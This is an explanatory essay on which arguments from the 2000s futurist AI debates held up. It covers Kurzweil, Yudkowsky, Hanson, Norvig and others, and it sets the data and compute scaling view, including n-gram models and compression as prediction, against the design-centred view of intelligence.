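# Which Arguments from the 2000s Futurist Debates about AI Held Up

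## The debates of the 2000s and how to judge them now

Between about 2000 and 2011, a loose group of futurists, AI researchers, economists and technologists argued in public about what it would take to build machine intelligence, how quickly it would overtake people, and who would own it. Most of them had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with a person's broad range of abilities rather than skill at one task. Many also spoke of a "singularity", the point at which intellects greater than ours take over the course of events. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* credits the first clear statement of this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". A 1993 paper by the computer scientist and novelist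 Vernor Vinge gave the idea a much wider audience.

Only a minority took this seriously. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that most academic and industrial AI researchers remained deeply sceptical of such talk (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

### Where the arguing took place

The first venues for these debates were mailing lists. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 to promote an optimistic, technology-minded philosophy, and Bostrom thinks its email list, the Extropians, may have mattered more than anything else the institute did. He remembers the posts as very uneven in quality, with the best well ahead of the books and journals of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, created a second list, SL4, for superintelligent AI and related subjects. The name means "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale ranking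 future technologies by how much they would unsettle people. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, was founded in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The Accelerating Change conferences ran at Stanford from 2003 to 2005. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known futurist of the period, was on the programme of the first via a "3D telepresence lectern", according to KurzweilAI's *Accelerating-change conference announced* (2003). The 2005 meeting covered both artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification (IA), which means using technology to make people more capable instead of building machines that think on their own. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) announced that roughly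 half the speakers would cover each.

The Singularity Institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel then started the Singularity Summits in 2006, also at Stanford. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* puts the usual attendance at over 800. Both sceptics and believers spoke there. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

Three events in 2008 made the disagreements clearer. The programme of the AGI-08 research conference is a fair guide to what people trying to build general intelligence then worked on. The AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference* (2008) lists six talks on designs for whole minds and a further session on reasoning. One session of four talks covered both neural networks and brain modelling, and no title mentions a language model. In November, Goertzel, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro and Barney Pell sat on an AI panel at the Convergence08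 meeting in Mountain View, California, as Self-Aware Systems' *Convergence 08 AI Panel* records. The same month, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, chiefly about whether one AI project might suddenly outrun the rest of the world. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. MIRI published an e-book of the debate in 2013, and LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts, recommends it to newcomers.

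| Participant | Who they were |
|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) |
| Vernor Vinge | Computer scientist and science-fiction writer |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow at the Singularity Institute, who hoped to build a self-improving AI |
| Robin Hanson | Economist, Extropians regular and founder of Overcoming Bias |
| Peter Norvig | AI researcher at Google |
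| Ben Goertzel | AGI researcher behind the open-source project OpenCog |
| Steve Omohundro | Computer scientist who studied how self-improving AI would behave |
| Barney Pell | AI researcher and founder of the search company Powerset |
| Douglas Lenat | Creator of Cyc, a vast hand-built store of common knowledge |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist at MIT |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive scientist, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* |
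| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association |
| Hal Finney | Programmer and Extropians regular |
| John Smart | President of the Acceleration Studies Foundation |

### What AI could and could not do in 2005

Search was AI's most widely used success. Google answered about 600 million queries a day in 2005, averaging 2.7 words each, according to the Acceleration Studies Foundation. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, had already beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of positions.

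*Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) explained that most commercial translation systems still used vocabularies and grammars written by linguists, whereas Google's researchers fed a computer billions of words of text. In the textbook version of the statistical method, the program takes a foreign sentence *f* and looks for the English sentence *e* that maximises P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The program learns P(*f* | *e*), which measures how well *e* accounts for *f*, from documents that people have already translated. It learns P(*e*), which measures how much *e* resembles ordinary English, from English text alone. Engineers already called P(*e*) the language model.

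In 2005 Google entered this system in a US government evaluation of translation from Arabic and Chinese into English. It beat IBM, the translation company Systran and several universities by a wide margin in the four tests it entered, according to Global by Design's *Google Wins Machine Translation Showdown*. Two years later, the Reuters report *Google Seeks World of Instant Translations* (Tanner, 2007) described the quality as still imperfect but better than what came before.

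Computers could not yet hold a conversation. The 2005 conference held a debate on whether people might be able to talk to computers in simple, natural sentences by 2015, and the organisers suggested that success could be the most important AI breakthrough of a lifetime. Their examples of future requests included asking an oven, "Tell me how to bake a pie". No program of the time could write a decent essay or turn a plain description into working software. People had to rebuild a system that did one job well before it could do another.

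### Written knowledge and learned knowledge

Many of the disputes involved two ways of getting knowledge into a machine. One was symbolic AI, in which people write facts and rules in a formal language and a program reasons over them. Cyc was the most ambitious case. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), explains that Cyc stores the belief that Bob works as an engineer by linking an entry for Bob to an entry for engineer through a relation called "works-as". An inference engine then chains such statements, called axioms, into proofs. Cyc's makers now count about 25 million axioms.

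A neural network consists of layers of simple units and contains no such statements. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. A training procedure, rather than the programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers.

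Today's language models are systems trained to predict the next piece of text, which can then answer questions, write and reason in words. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts a very large body of text or other data. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model learns by trial and reward. For example, it attempts a mathematics problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of work that scored well more likely. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions and reacting to the results. A coding agent, for example, edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

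The futurists had their own vocabulary. Hanson distinguished a mind's *architecture*, its basic design, from its *content*, the knowledge and skill it has accumulated. Yudkowsky's *seed AI* was a planned system, modest at first, that would improve its own design until it surpassed people. *Whole brain emulation* meant scanning a human brain in detail and running the copy as software, which would produce machine intelligence without anyone having to understand how intelligence works.

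People also debated how fast the transition to superhuman AI would be. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, called it a soft takeoff if it took years, perhaps with people still disputing when it had begun and ended. A hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors". Others also counted a transition that took weeks as a hard takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" for a hard takeoff inside a single project.

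As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are language models that work as agents, alone or in large teams, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. The best open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. Methods for making AI systems reliably do what people intend are still imperfect.

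### Judging old arguments

In 2023, 1a3orn reread the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and asked whether later events would have surprised someone who believed Hanson in 2008 more or less than someone who believed Yudkowsky. By that test, 1a3orn judged Hanson's record slightly better.

If one view made an outcome 80% likely and its rival made it 20% likely, seeing that outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by four. Someone who was unsure which outcome would happen gains or loses little credit either way. 1a3orn counts the progress of AI ahead of brain emulation as only a small point for Yudkowsky because both men had openly been unsure which would come first. This test is hard to apply in practice because people in these debates seldom gave probabilities for their claims, so later readers have to supply them and can be generous or harsh.

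Judging arguments by surprise mostly tests their conclusions. A person can also be right for the wrong reason, so each argument here is judged on whether its conclusion came true and whether it did so for the reason given. In the 2005 debate on talking computers, the conclusion was right but only some of the reasons were. The Acceleration Studies Foundation expected help from faster computers, growing stores of human conversation, statistical methods and "better ontologies", meaning hand-made systems of rules about how things relate. It also imagined search queries doubling in length every seven years until they became sentences. People do now converse with computers. Computing power, human text and statistical learning made this possible, while the ontologies contributed almost nothing and fluent conversation did not develop from search queries. The distinction matters for anyone deciding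 whom to trust next time, because mistaken reasoning that happened to reach the right answer gives no particular reason to expect another. Missed dates matter less, because someone can identify the right mechanism and still misjudge how long it will take.

Some claims are too vague to be judged right or wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, whom Fisher and Severini count among the forerunners of the singularity idea, predicted that the progress of thought would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The wording is loose enough for an enthusiast to call it uncannily good and a sceptic to call it empty. One reader of 1a3orn's review compared the knack of writing such claims to astrology. It is fairest to give writers of the 2000s neither credit nor blame for claims this vague.

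Hindsight can also bias which quotations people choose. Years of mailing-list posts contain lines that could make almost any regular poster look prescient or foolish. 1a3orn tried to limit this by judging a single document of about 700 pages and mostly counting claims that people had made more than once. People's memories of the debates can be unreliable too. Yudkowsky later recalled having argued against Hanson that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", which suggests that one general design can cover many fields. 1a3orn searched the e-book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. The e-book leaves out some of the exchange, so Yudkowsky may still have made it, but the failed search is a good reason to rely on what people wrote at the time.

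Many of these disputes were also only partly about AI. Fisher and Severini argue that they depend on how one reads the history of technology, and especially on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, how long a stretch of history is a sound basis for forecasts, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. Their best example is Kurzweil's quarrel with the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil drew much of his data from Modis and saw exponential growth in it, but Modis saw the middle of an S-curve that would flatten. An S-curve with ceiling *L* and midpoint *m* has the form *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))). Well before the midpoint, this is almost exactly the exponential *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)), so early data fit both men's interpretations. The ceiling is also hard to guess. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off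 at around 72%; in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

Hanson and Yudkowsky knew they had this problem. They kept returning to whether one may forecast AI with ideas that had never yet predicted anything, and early chapters of their debate have titles such as "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and "Whence Your Abstractions?". Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that answers to their three questions are not open to scientific proof. That now looks too strong for the first question, because once a machine can converse, write and finish a skilled programmer's day of work, the remaining dispute is largely about how to use the word "intelligence". Their point holds up better for the third, because we cannot tell from a few years of fast progress when the trend will change.

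Other questions are still open, especially whether a hard takeoff will happen. None has happened as of December 2026, but Vinge's definition includes a lack of obvious precursors, so anyone who accepts it would not expect to have seen signs of one.

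## The view that intelligence comes from data and computing power

Some people in the 2000s thought AI needed more text to learn from and faster computers more than it needed a better theory of thinking. Language researchers at Microsoft and Google came to this view through experiments. Matt Mahoney and Marcus Hutter reached something close to it from the mathematics of data compression, while Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Larry Page argued from the brain and the genome. They disagreed about how near general intelligence was, and Google's Peter Norvig, who had some of the best evidence for the power of data, was among the most cautious.

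### More text or better algorithms

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted a better grammar checker, and they first tried training existing programs on much more text. They started there because modifying the standard learning algorithms, exploring new ones and designing more sophisticated features for the programs to use all looked expensive.

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used a simple task in which a program fills a blank in a sentence by choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Nobody has to label examples by hand, because any carefully edited text already contains the right answers. Banko and Brill gathered a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose, about a thousand times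 more than anyone had used for the task before. They trained four learning programs on larger and larger parts of this collection, tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text, and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words.

Accuracy was still rising at a billion words. It followed a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the amount of text, *A* ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N* for *N* words, so each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by about the same amount, *b*. The line must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot pass 100%, but none of the programs' accuracy was close to levelling off at a million words, the amount researchers normally used.

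Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst of five programs, when trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on a million. One almost trivial program looked only at the words just before and after a gap and chose whatever had most often appeared between them. With ten million words, it beat every other program trained on one million. It had seemed among the best at one million words but was the worst at a billion, so ranking programs on a small collection could be badly misleading. Banko and Brill suggested that their field put more effort into collecting text and less into comparing algorithms on the small collections it already had.

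They also examined a sample of the mistakes that one program still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% of these to informative words that were missing from the training text, a problem that more text might fix. Another 42% came from sentences where the nearby words were not enough to determine the right answer. More examples of the same kind would not help with these, because the program needed to use more of the sentence or understand it.

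In *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, Curran and Osborne (2002) tested whether a billion words were enough to estimate something as basic as how often each word occurs. The estimate settled down for many words, but for some it never did. They concluded that researchers still had to pay attention to the statistical model as well as the amount of data.

The bigger practical problem was labelling, because most language tasks of the time needed people to mark up the examples, for instance by tagging each word as a noun or a verb. Banko and Brill estimated that checking tags on a billion words, at 5.5 seconds a tag and $10 an hour, would cost about $15 million. To avoid the expense, they tried training ten versions of a program on a small labelled collection and adding new examples whenever all ten agreed on the answer. In choosing between "then" and "than", accuracy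 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% when the method drew on 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% at 500 million. Training on a billion words with correct labels gave 98.8%.

Training a system to choose between confusable words required no hand-labelled data, because the correct word was already in the text. Predicting the next word has the same advantage and works on any text in any language, so language modelling was unusually well placed to benefit from the growth of the web.

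### Google's tables of word counts

One half of Google's translation system learned from human translations and was limited by their shortage, while the other half, the language model P(*e*), could learn from any English text.

In 2005 Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, gave a talk that alarmed many translation researchers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes the talk from the memory of a co-author who attended. Och showed a bar chart of translation quality against the number of words in the training text, in which every doubling of the text raised quality by about the same amount. The last system had trained on well over a trillion words, using more than a thousand processor cores. Academics worried about the grant applications they had already submitted, and doctoral students worried about whether their dissertations still mattered.

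Norvig presented similar evidence at the Accelerating Change conference that September. According to notes in *Accelerating Change, AI, and Peter Norvig* (2005), he joked that nobody knew how to do machine learning, then showed Arabic translation becoming more accurate as the system received more example translations, even though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. Norvig called Google's role "AI in the middle", between human authors and human readers.

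Google published the details two years later in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007), which described language models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). These models were tables of how often each *n*-gram, a sequence of *n* consecutive tokens, occurred. The largest held 300 billion *n*-grams.

The method for turning counts into predictions was so crude that its inventors named it Stupid Backoff. Let *h* be the last few words and *w* a candidate for the next one. If *w* has followed *h* in the training text, its score is the share of the time that it did so:

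*S*(*w* | *h*) = *C*(*h*, *w*) / *C*(*h*)

where *C* stands for a count. If *w* has never followed *h*, the program drops the first word of *h*, tries again with the shorter phrase, and multiplies the result by 0.4 as a penalty.

If the phrase "how to bake a" occurs 1,000 times and "pie" comes next in 50 of them, "pie" scores 50/1,000, or 0.05. Suppose "quiche" never follows "how to bake a" or "to bake a", but follows 20 of the 10,000 occurrences of "bake a". The program has to drop two words to find a match and multiplies the score by 0.4 for each, so "quiche" scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.00032, which is low but not zero.

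These scores are not probabilities, since they do not add up to one, and statisticians had devised much more careful ways of handling unseen phrases. Yet *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) notes that Stupid Backoff performed about as well as one of the best of these methods on very large collections. This was good evidence for the data researchers' view, because a cleverer formula mattered less when there was enough text.

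The gains from each doubling were steady but small, and they depended on the kind of text. Researchers measured them in BLEU points, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches that of human translators. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) gives the Google paper's figures as about 0.5 points per doubling for news text and 0.15 for general web pages. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would therefore add about 5 points with news and 1.5 with web pages. Few universities had the resources for many doublings, unlike a company with enormous data centres.

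Google's translation team also offered other researchers its word counts from a trillion words of public web pages, explaining that "there's no data like more data" (KDnuggets, 2006).

### The argument for memorising

Alon Halevy, Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all then at Google, turned this experience into a general argument in their 2009 paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They began by contrasting physics, where a formula as short as *f* = *ma* explains a great deal, with English, where a grammar of more than 1,700 pages is still incomplete. They thought language researchers should stop looking for elegant theories and accept the complexity.

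"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) offered an explanation for why machine learning had done best at translation and speech recognition, which are harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic. It argued that people translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, and so produce huge numbers of examples to learn from, whereas people rarely label nouns and verbs unless a researcher pays them to. The paper concluded that researchers should look for tasks where the data already existed.

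"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also argued that memorising phrases can be useful even though there are infinitely many grammatical sentences. People care about a finite number of distinctions, and for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering them. The paper cited work by James Hays and Alexei Efros on removing an unwanted object from a photograph and filling the hole with a piece of another picture. The same algorithm gave poor results with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite good results with millions. The paper also argued for keeping unusual phrases in a model. Each hardly ever occurs, but together they make up much of what people write, so a model that discards them loses a lot of what there is to learn.

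The alternative, writing knowledge down by hand, was very expensive. Halevy and colleagues reported that Project Halo had encoded knowledge from a chemistry textbook well, but for $10,000 a page. The web then had about a trillion pages, so encoding them all at that rate would have cost ten thousand trillion dollars.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" ended by advising researchers to choose methods that could learn from unlabelled data, since there is so much more of it, and pretraining does this. The paper's advice on representation held up less well. It recommended sticking to the words people already use, and warned that abstract representations without a counterpart in language were hard to learn and tended to lose information. The neural networks behind today's language models learn such representations, as long lists of numbers that nobody has named.

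In October 2005 the historian George Dyson visited Google, which was then scanning books on a large scale. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2005) recalled one of his hosts explaining that the books were not for people. "We are scanning them to be read by an AI", the host told him. A remark by one unnamed employee is weak evidence of a company plan, but it shows that someone at Google had thought of giving a machine a library to read, which is roughly what AI companies later did.

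### Prediction as compression

Mahoney and Hutter cared about text for a different reason. They thought that the ability to predict text was a measure of intelligence, and that file compression could score that ability exactly.

A good compressor gives short codes to what it expects and long codes to what surprises it. If its model assigns the next symbol a probability *p*, the ideal code for that symbol is −log₂ *p* bits long. The length of a whole text is the sum over its symbols:

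*L* = Σ −log₂ *p*(next symbol | what came before)

If the model gives a symbol a probability of 1/2, storing it takes 1 bit. A symbol with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, and a symbol with probability 1 takes none. A 100 MB plain text file holds 100 million characters at 8 bits each. A model that averages 1 bit per character compresses it to 100 million bits, or 12.5 MB. To restore the file, the decompressor runs the same model, makes the same predictions and uses the stored bits to identify each symbol.

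The code is shortest on average when the model's probabilities match the real ones. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney argued that matching them takes knowledge of the world. Someone who can answer "What are roses?" can also guess how "Roses are" continues, and Mahoney thought both draw on the same knowledge. To extend the example, predicting the end of "the milk had been out of the fridge for a week and smelled" takes some knowledge of milk. Predicting the end of "4,817 plus 2,366 equals" takes arithmetic, because very few such sums appear in any collection of text, so a program cannot rely on having seen the answer.

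Conversation then follows from the rules of probability. A perfect model of text knows how likely any exchange is, so it can work out how likely each answer is once somebody has asked a question:

P(answer | question) = P(question, answer) / P(question)

A machine that picked its answers with these probabilities would respond as people do. Mahoney (2006) therefore argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation.

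Hutter came to compression through the theory of intelligent agents. He had defined AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it gave Hutter a reason to think that finding short descriptions of data is central to intelligence. In 2006 he launched the Hutter Prize, which pays people for compressing a sample of human knowledge. Mahoney's *About the Test Data* specifies that the sample was the first 100 million bytes of an English Wikipedia file from March 2006. The rules count the size of the decompression program along with the compressed file, because an entrant could otherwise store the text in the program.

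Compression programs could also be compared with people. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had asked people to guess the next letter of a passage and estimated from their success that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1999 no compression program had reached even 1.3. Mahoney plotted how compression improved with the amount of text and extended the trend to Shannon's range. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status* he concluded that AI was close to being solved and would need between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text, or at most about 10 GB. He described the right method, but his estimate was far too low, because leading language models have since trained on thousands of times the upper figure.

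Pretraining a language model minimises the same sum of negative log probabilities that gives the length of a file compressed with that model, usually with a different base for the logarithm. The training score is therefore a compression score, and Mahoney and Hutter had chosen the right quantity years before anyone built a conversational system by minimising it.

The argument is weaker when applied to imperfect predictors. A perfect predictor must be able to reason, but a mediocre one can improve a great deal by learning spelling, common phrases and the layout of Wikipedia articles, which account for most of the bits. Reasoning may decide only a few words on a page, so a large gain in compression can come with hardly any gain in reasoning. The prize's rules also worked against the systems that later vindicated its premise. A model whose weights fill hundreds of gigabytes can never save enough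 space on a 100 MB file to offset its own size. Progress in the contest has come in small steps. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page reports an award of €8,260 to Artemyi Margaritov for beating the baseline by 1%.

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, drew a similar idea from neuroscience in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He argued that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what the senses will report next. If someone moved your front door handle by a few centimetres while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even though you had not been thinking about it. Hawkins took this to mean that the brain constantly makes a vast number of small predictions, and that understanding something is largely being able to predict it. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating Change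 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005) lists two conference speakers on models inspired by the book. Unlike Mahoney, Hawkins wanted to model machines on the cortex, so he shared the emphasis on prediction but not the view that data and computing power would be enough.

### The brain as a target for hardware

In his 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a person. He started from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement as well as sensing light. Programmers had already written robot vision software that detected the same things. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about a million points ten times a second, or ten million detections a second. Software needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second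 in all. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina's processing tissue, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Kurzweil's best-known estimate, from 1999, instead counted the brain's parts. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by about 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* he added estimates like Moravec's. The engineer Lloyd Watts had modelled the brain regions that locate sounds and found they needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second. Those regions hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which suggests around 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Kurzweil settled on a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ and used the top of it to be safe. A single AI chip now falls within that range.

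Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures differ by a factor of 200, and both rest on bold assumptions. Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain is about as easy to imitate as the retina, and Kurzweil that a connection between neurons does something like a simple calculation. Neither thought the uncertainty mattered much, because they expected computing power to keep growing exponentially. If it doubles every year, a factor of 200 takes less than eight years to make up.

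A fast enough computer still needs a program. Moravec thought the programs would follow, because AI researchers had spent decades on machines about as powerful as an insect's nervous system and so had never had a fair chance to test their ideas. He compared growing computing power to a flood that had already covered the lowlands of arithmetic and record-keeping, was reaching the foothills of chess and theorem proving, and would in time reach the high ground.

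Kurzweil expected the software for artificial intelligence to come from studying the brain. He thought scanners would become sharp enough to show individual connections at work, and that researchers would use the scans to build a mathematical model of each brain region and test it against the region itself. Engineers would then combine the models and improve on them. Unlike whole brain emulation, this plan required only the brain's general methods, not a copy of any particular person. Although today's language models did not come from brain scans, the plan made his forecast look safer at the time, because scanning was improving steadily and seemed certain to produce the software eventually, even without new ideas about intelligence.

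Larry Page, Google's co-founder, thought the program might be simple enough to find without scanning anyone. In a February 2007 speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he said that human DNA is about 600 MB compressed, smaller than Linux or Windows, and that this includes the instructions for "booting up your brain", according to James Bowery's transcript in *Google Founder* (2007). Uncompressed, the genome is about 750 MB, since it has about three billion letters of four kinds, each worth 2 bits. Page inferred that the brain's algorithms are probably not very complicated, and that AI would take "a lot of computation" more than clever ideas. He also thought AI was closer than most people believed. Modha (2007), in *Google and AI*, likewise reports that Page offered this as a guess.

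Whatever design a newborn's brain has does fit in 600 MB, along with the plans for every other organ, so a mind does not need millions of hand-written rules to get started. But a short program can still be very hard to find. 600 MB is 4.8 billion bits, and the human genome took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. More computing power helps with the search only if researchers have some idea of where to look.

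The genome also leaves out most of what an adult knows. In the online discussion that followed his transcript, Bowery observed that children inherit words as well as genes, and that words carry what earlier generations worked hard to learn. This fits well with the data researchers' case, because if the inborn design is small and culture supplies much of the rest, a machine with a fairly simple design might learn a great deal by reading.

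### What the data researchers did not claim

Most of the data researchers worked with tables of counts and knew the limits of those tables, so their arguments were not forecasts of today's language models. Mahoney agreed with Page about brute force but explained how slowly more text improved the results. In the same online discussion, he estimated that a program looking for exact matches in 1 GB of text would usually find them for phrases of about three words, and that 10 TB, ten thousand times as much text, would raise this to about five. "This is not AI", he wrote, "but it gets you closer." He thought a proper language model should treat "Alice gave Bob money" and "Bob was paid by Alice" as the same situation, which no amount of counting would achieve.

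Monz gives an example of the same weakness from Arabic translation. A system produced "press statements of controversial" where a person would have written "controversial press statements". The correct phrase did not occur in the system's training text, and the table could not represent the general rule that English adjectives come before nouns.

Neural networks could already do better. Schwenk and Koehn (2008), in *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, used "continuous space" models, neural networks that represent words as points in a space so that what they learn about one word carries over to similar ones. These added more than 2 BLEU points to a strong system. At the rate Monz gives for news text, gaining as much by adding data would have taken about four doublings. Google still kept its tables for years, and Saphra and colleagues report that its statistical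 translator was still a phrase lookup table when neural translation abruptly replaced the whole approach. Word counts still play a supporting role. *Infini-gram* (2024) used tables covering a trillion tokens to improve neural language models, and *The COUNT* (2026) scores words with Stupid Backoff.

Norvig, Google's director of research, did not think that data alone would produce general intelligence, either. *Google and Continuous Improvement*, an attendee's report of his talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, lists what he thought AGI would require. The first item is probabilistic first-order logic, which combines formal statements about objects and their relations with degrees of belief. Next come hierarchical representation and problem solving, and then learning that is efficient, works continuously and uses lots of data. He gave this list two years before he co-wrote the best-known defence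 of simple models and big data.

Norvig also doubted that AI would advance in sudden leaps. He said he was used to predicting improvements of 1% or 2%, whereas forecasts of AGI were about improvements of 100% or more. To see whether a breakthrough was coming, he had searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the words "unlike previous". Researchers had been claiming novelty in similar terms since 1968, and he saw no sign that they were now close to a major advance. He expected people to look back and realise that a great deal had changed, and described the singularity as "a period, not a point". The attendee came away thinking that Google would keep making steady improvements and leave the breakthrough to AGI to others.

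## The views that intelligence comes from design or from accumulated knowledge

Yudkowsky and Goertzel believed that someone first had to work out how the parts of a mind fit together, and that more data and faster computers would achieve little until then. Douglas Lenat thought that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and he set out to have people type in the missing knowledge. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research before he became an economist, largely agreed with Lenat and added evidence from the history of innovation. None of the four expected a simple learning program to become generally intelligent by training on raw data.

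### A mind as a system of parts

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described a mind as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, much as the rest of the body depends on the heart. The Singularity Institute announced the paper as its "shot at" a general theory of intelligence (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute releases Levels of Organization*).

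Yudkowsky blamed AI's earlier failures on what he called physics envy, the hope that one principle, such as logical deduction or parallel processing, would explain intelligence as neatly as an equation explains motion. He instead described intelligence as five levels, each built on the one before: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, the train of thought people notice in themselves.

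He asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb to show how much of thinking is unconscious. In less than a second, he pictured a pyramid with rounded edges. He reasoned that his mind must have picked out the triangle's shape and ignored its colour, noticed that triangles are flat and bulbs are solid, tried a pyramid, and then smoothed the edges because sharp glass cuts. A program that stores "light bulb" as a single symbol linked to other symbols cannot do this.

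Yudkowsky compared such programs to an attempt at arithmetic by people who do not know how addition works. They would have to enter every sum separately, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 21 + 16 = 37. A 32-bit number can take 2³² values, so a list of every sum of two such numbers would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. A short procedure for adding digits would replace the whole list. He admitted that the comparison was partly unfair, but suspected that many of the endless special cases in common-sense reasoning came from the same mistake.

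He was not much more impressed by learning algorithms. A neural network could learn many different tasks, but he saw it as a tool that might help in the early stages of building a mind. He thought people who boasted that neural networks shared the brain's parallel architecture should have compared them to an earthworm's brain.

### The argument from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that design mattered most was the small biological gap between people and chimpanzees. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he pointed out that the two species share about 95% of their DNA, have almost the same brain areas, and separated only about five million years ago.

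That is a short time for evolution to build complicated new machinery, and Yudkowsky's 2002 paper explains why with a hypothetical eye. Suppose an eye needs five parts, and the gene for each part is present in a random 20% of the population. Only one person in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would be born with a complete eye, so each gene would be useless to nearly everyone who carried it. Evolution therefore has to add one useful part at a time, and each has to become common before the next can build on it.

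Yet people, unlike chimpanzees, have built cities and developed sciences. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Yudkowsky thought this added far too little computing power to explain the difference in achievement. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as calling most of the difference "almost certainly algorithmic". Improvements also did not seem to get progressively harder for evolution to produce, since *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to emerge from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to emerge from *Homo habilis*. If a few changes to the brain's algorithms had achieved so much, a few good ideas might do the same for AI. Until those ideas were found, an almost complete mind might achieve very little, just as dialling 90% of a phone number correctly does not connect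 the call.

Hanson attributed the same gap to culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge could build up over generations. Culture brings only small benefits until a group has enough of it, so a modest biological difference could separate a species that accumulates knowledge from one that does not. He also thought that chimpanzees were clever enough for many human jobs but too unruly to hold them, like most undomesticated animals. Yudkowsky answered that Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother, learned a remarkable amount but never became a scientist.

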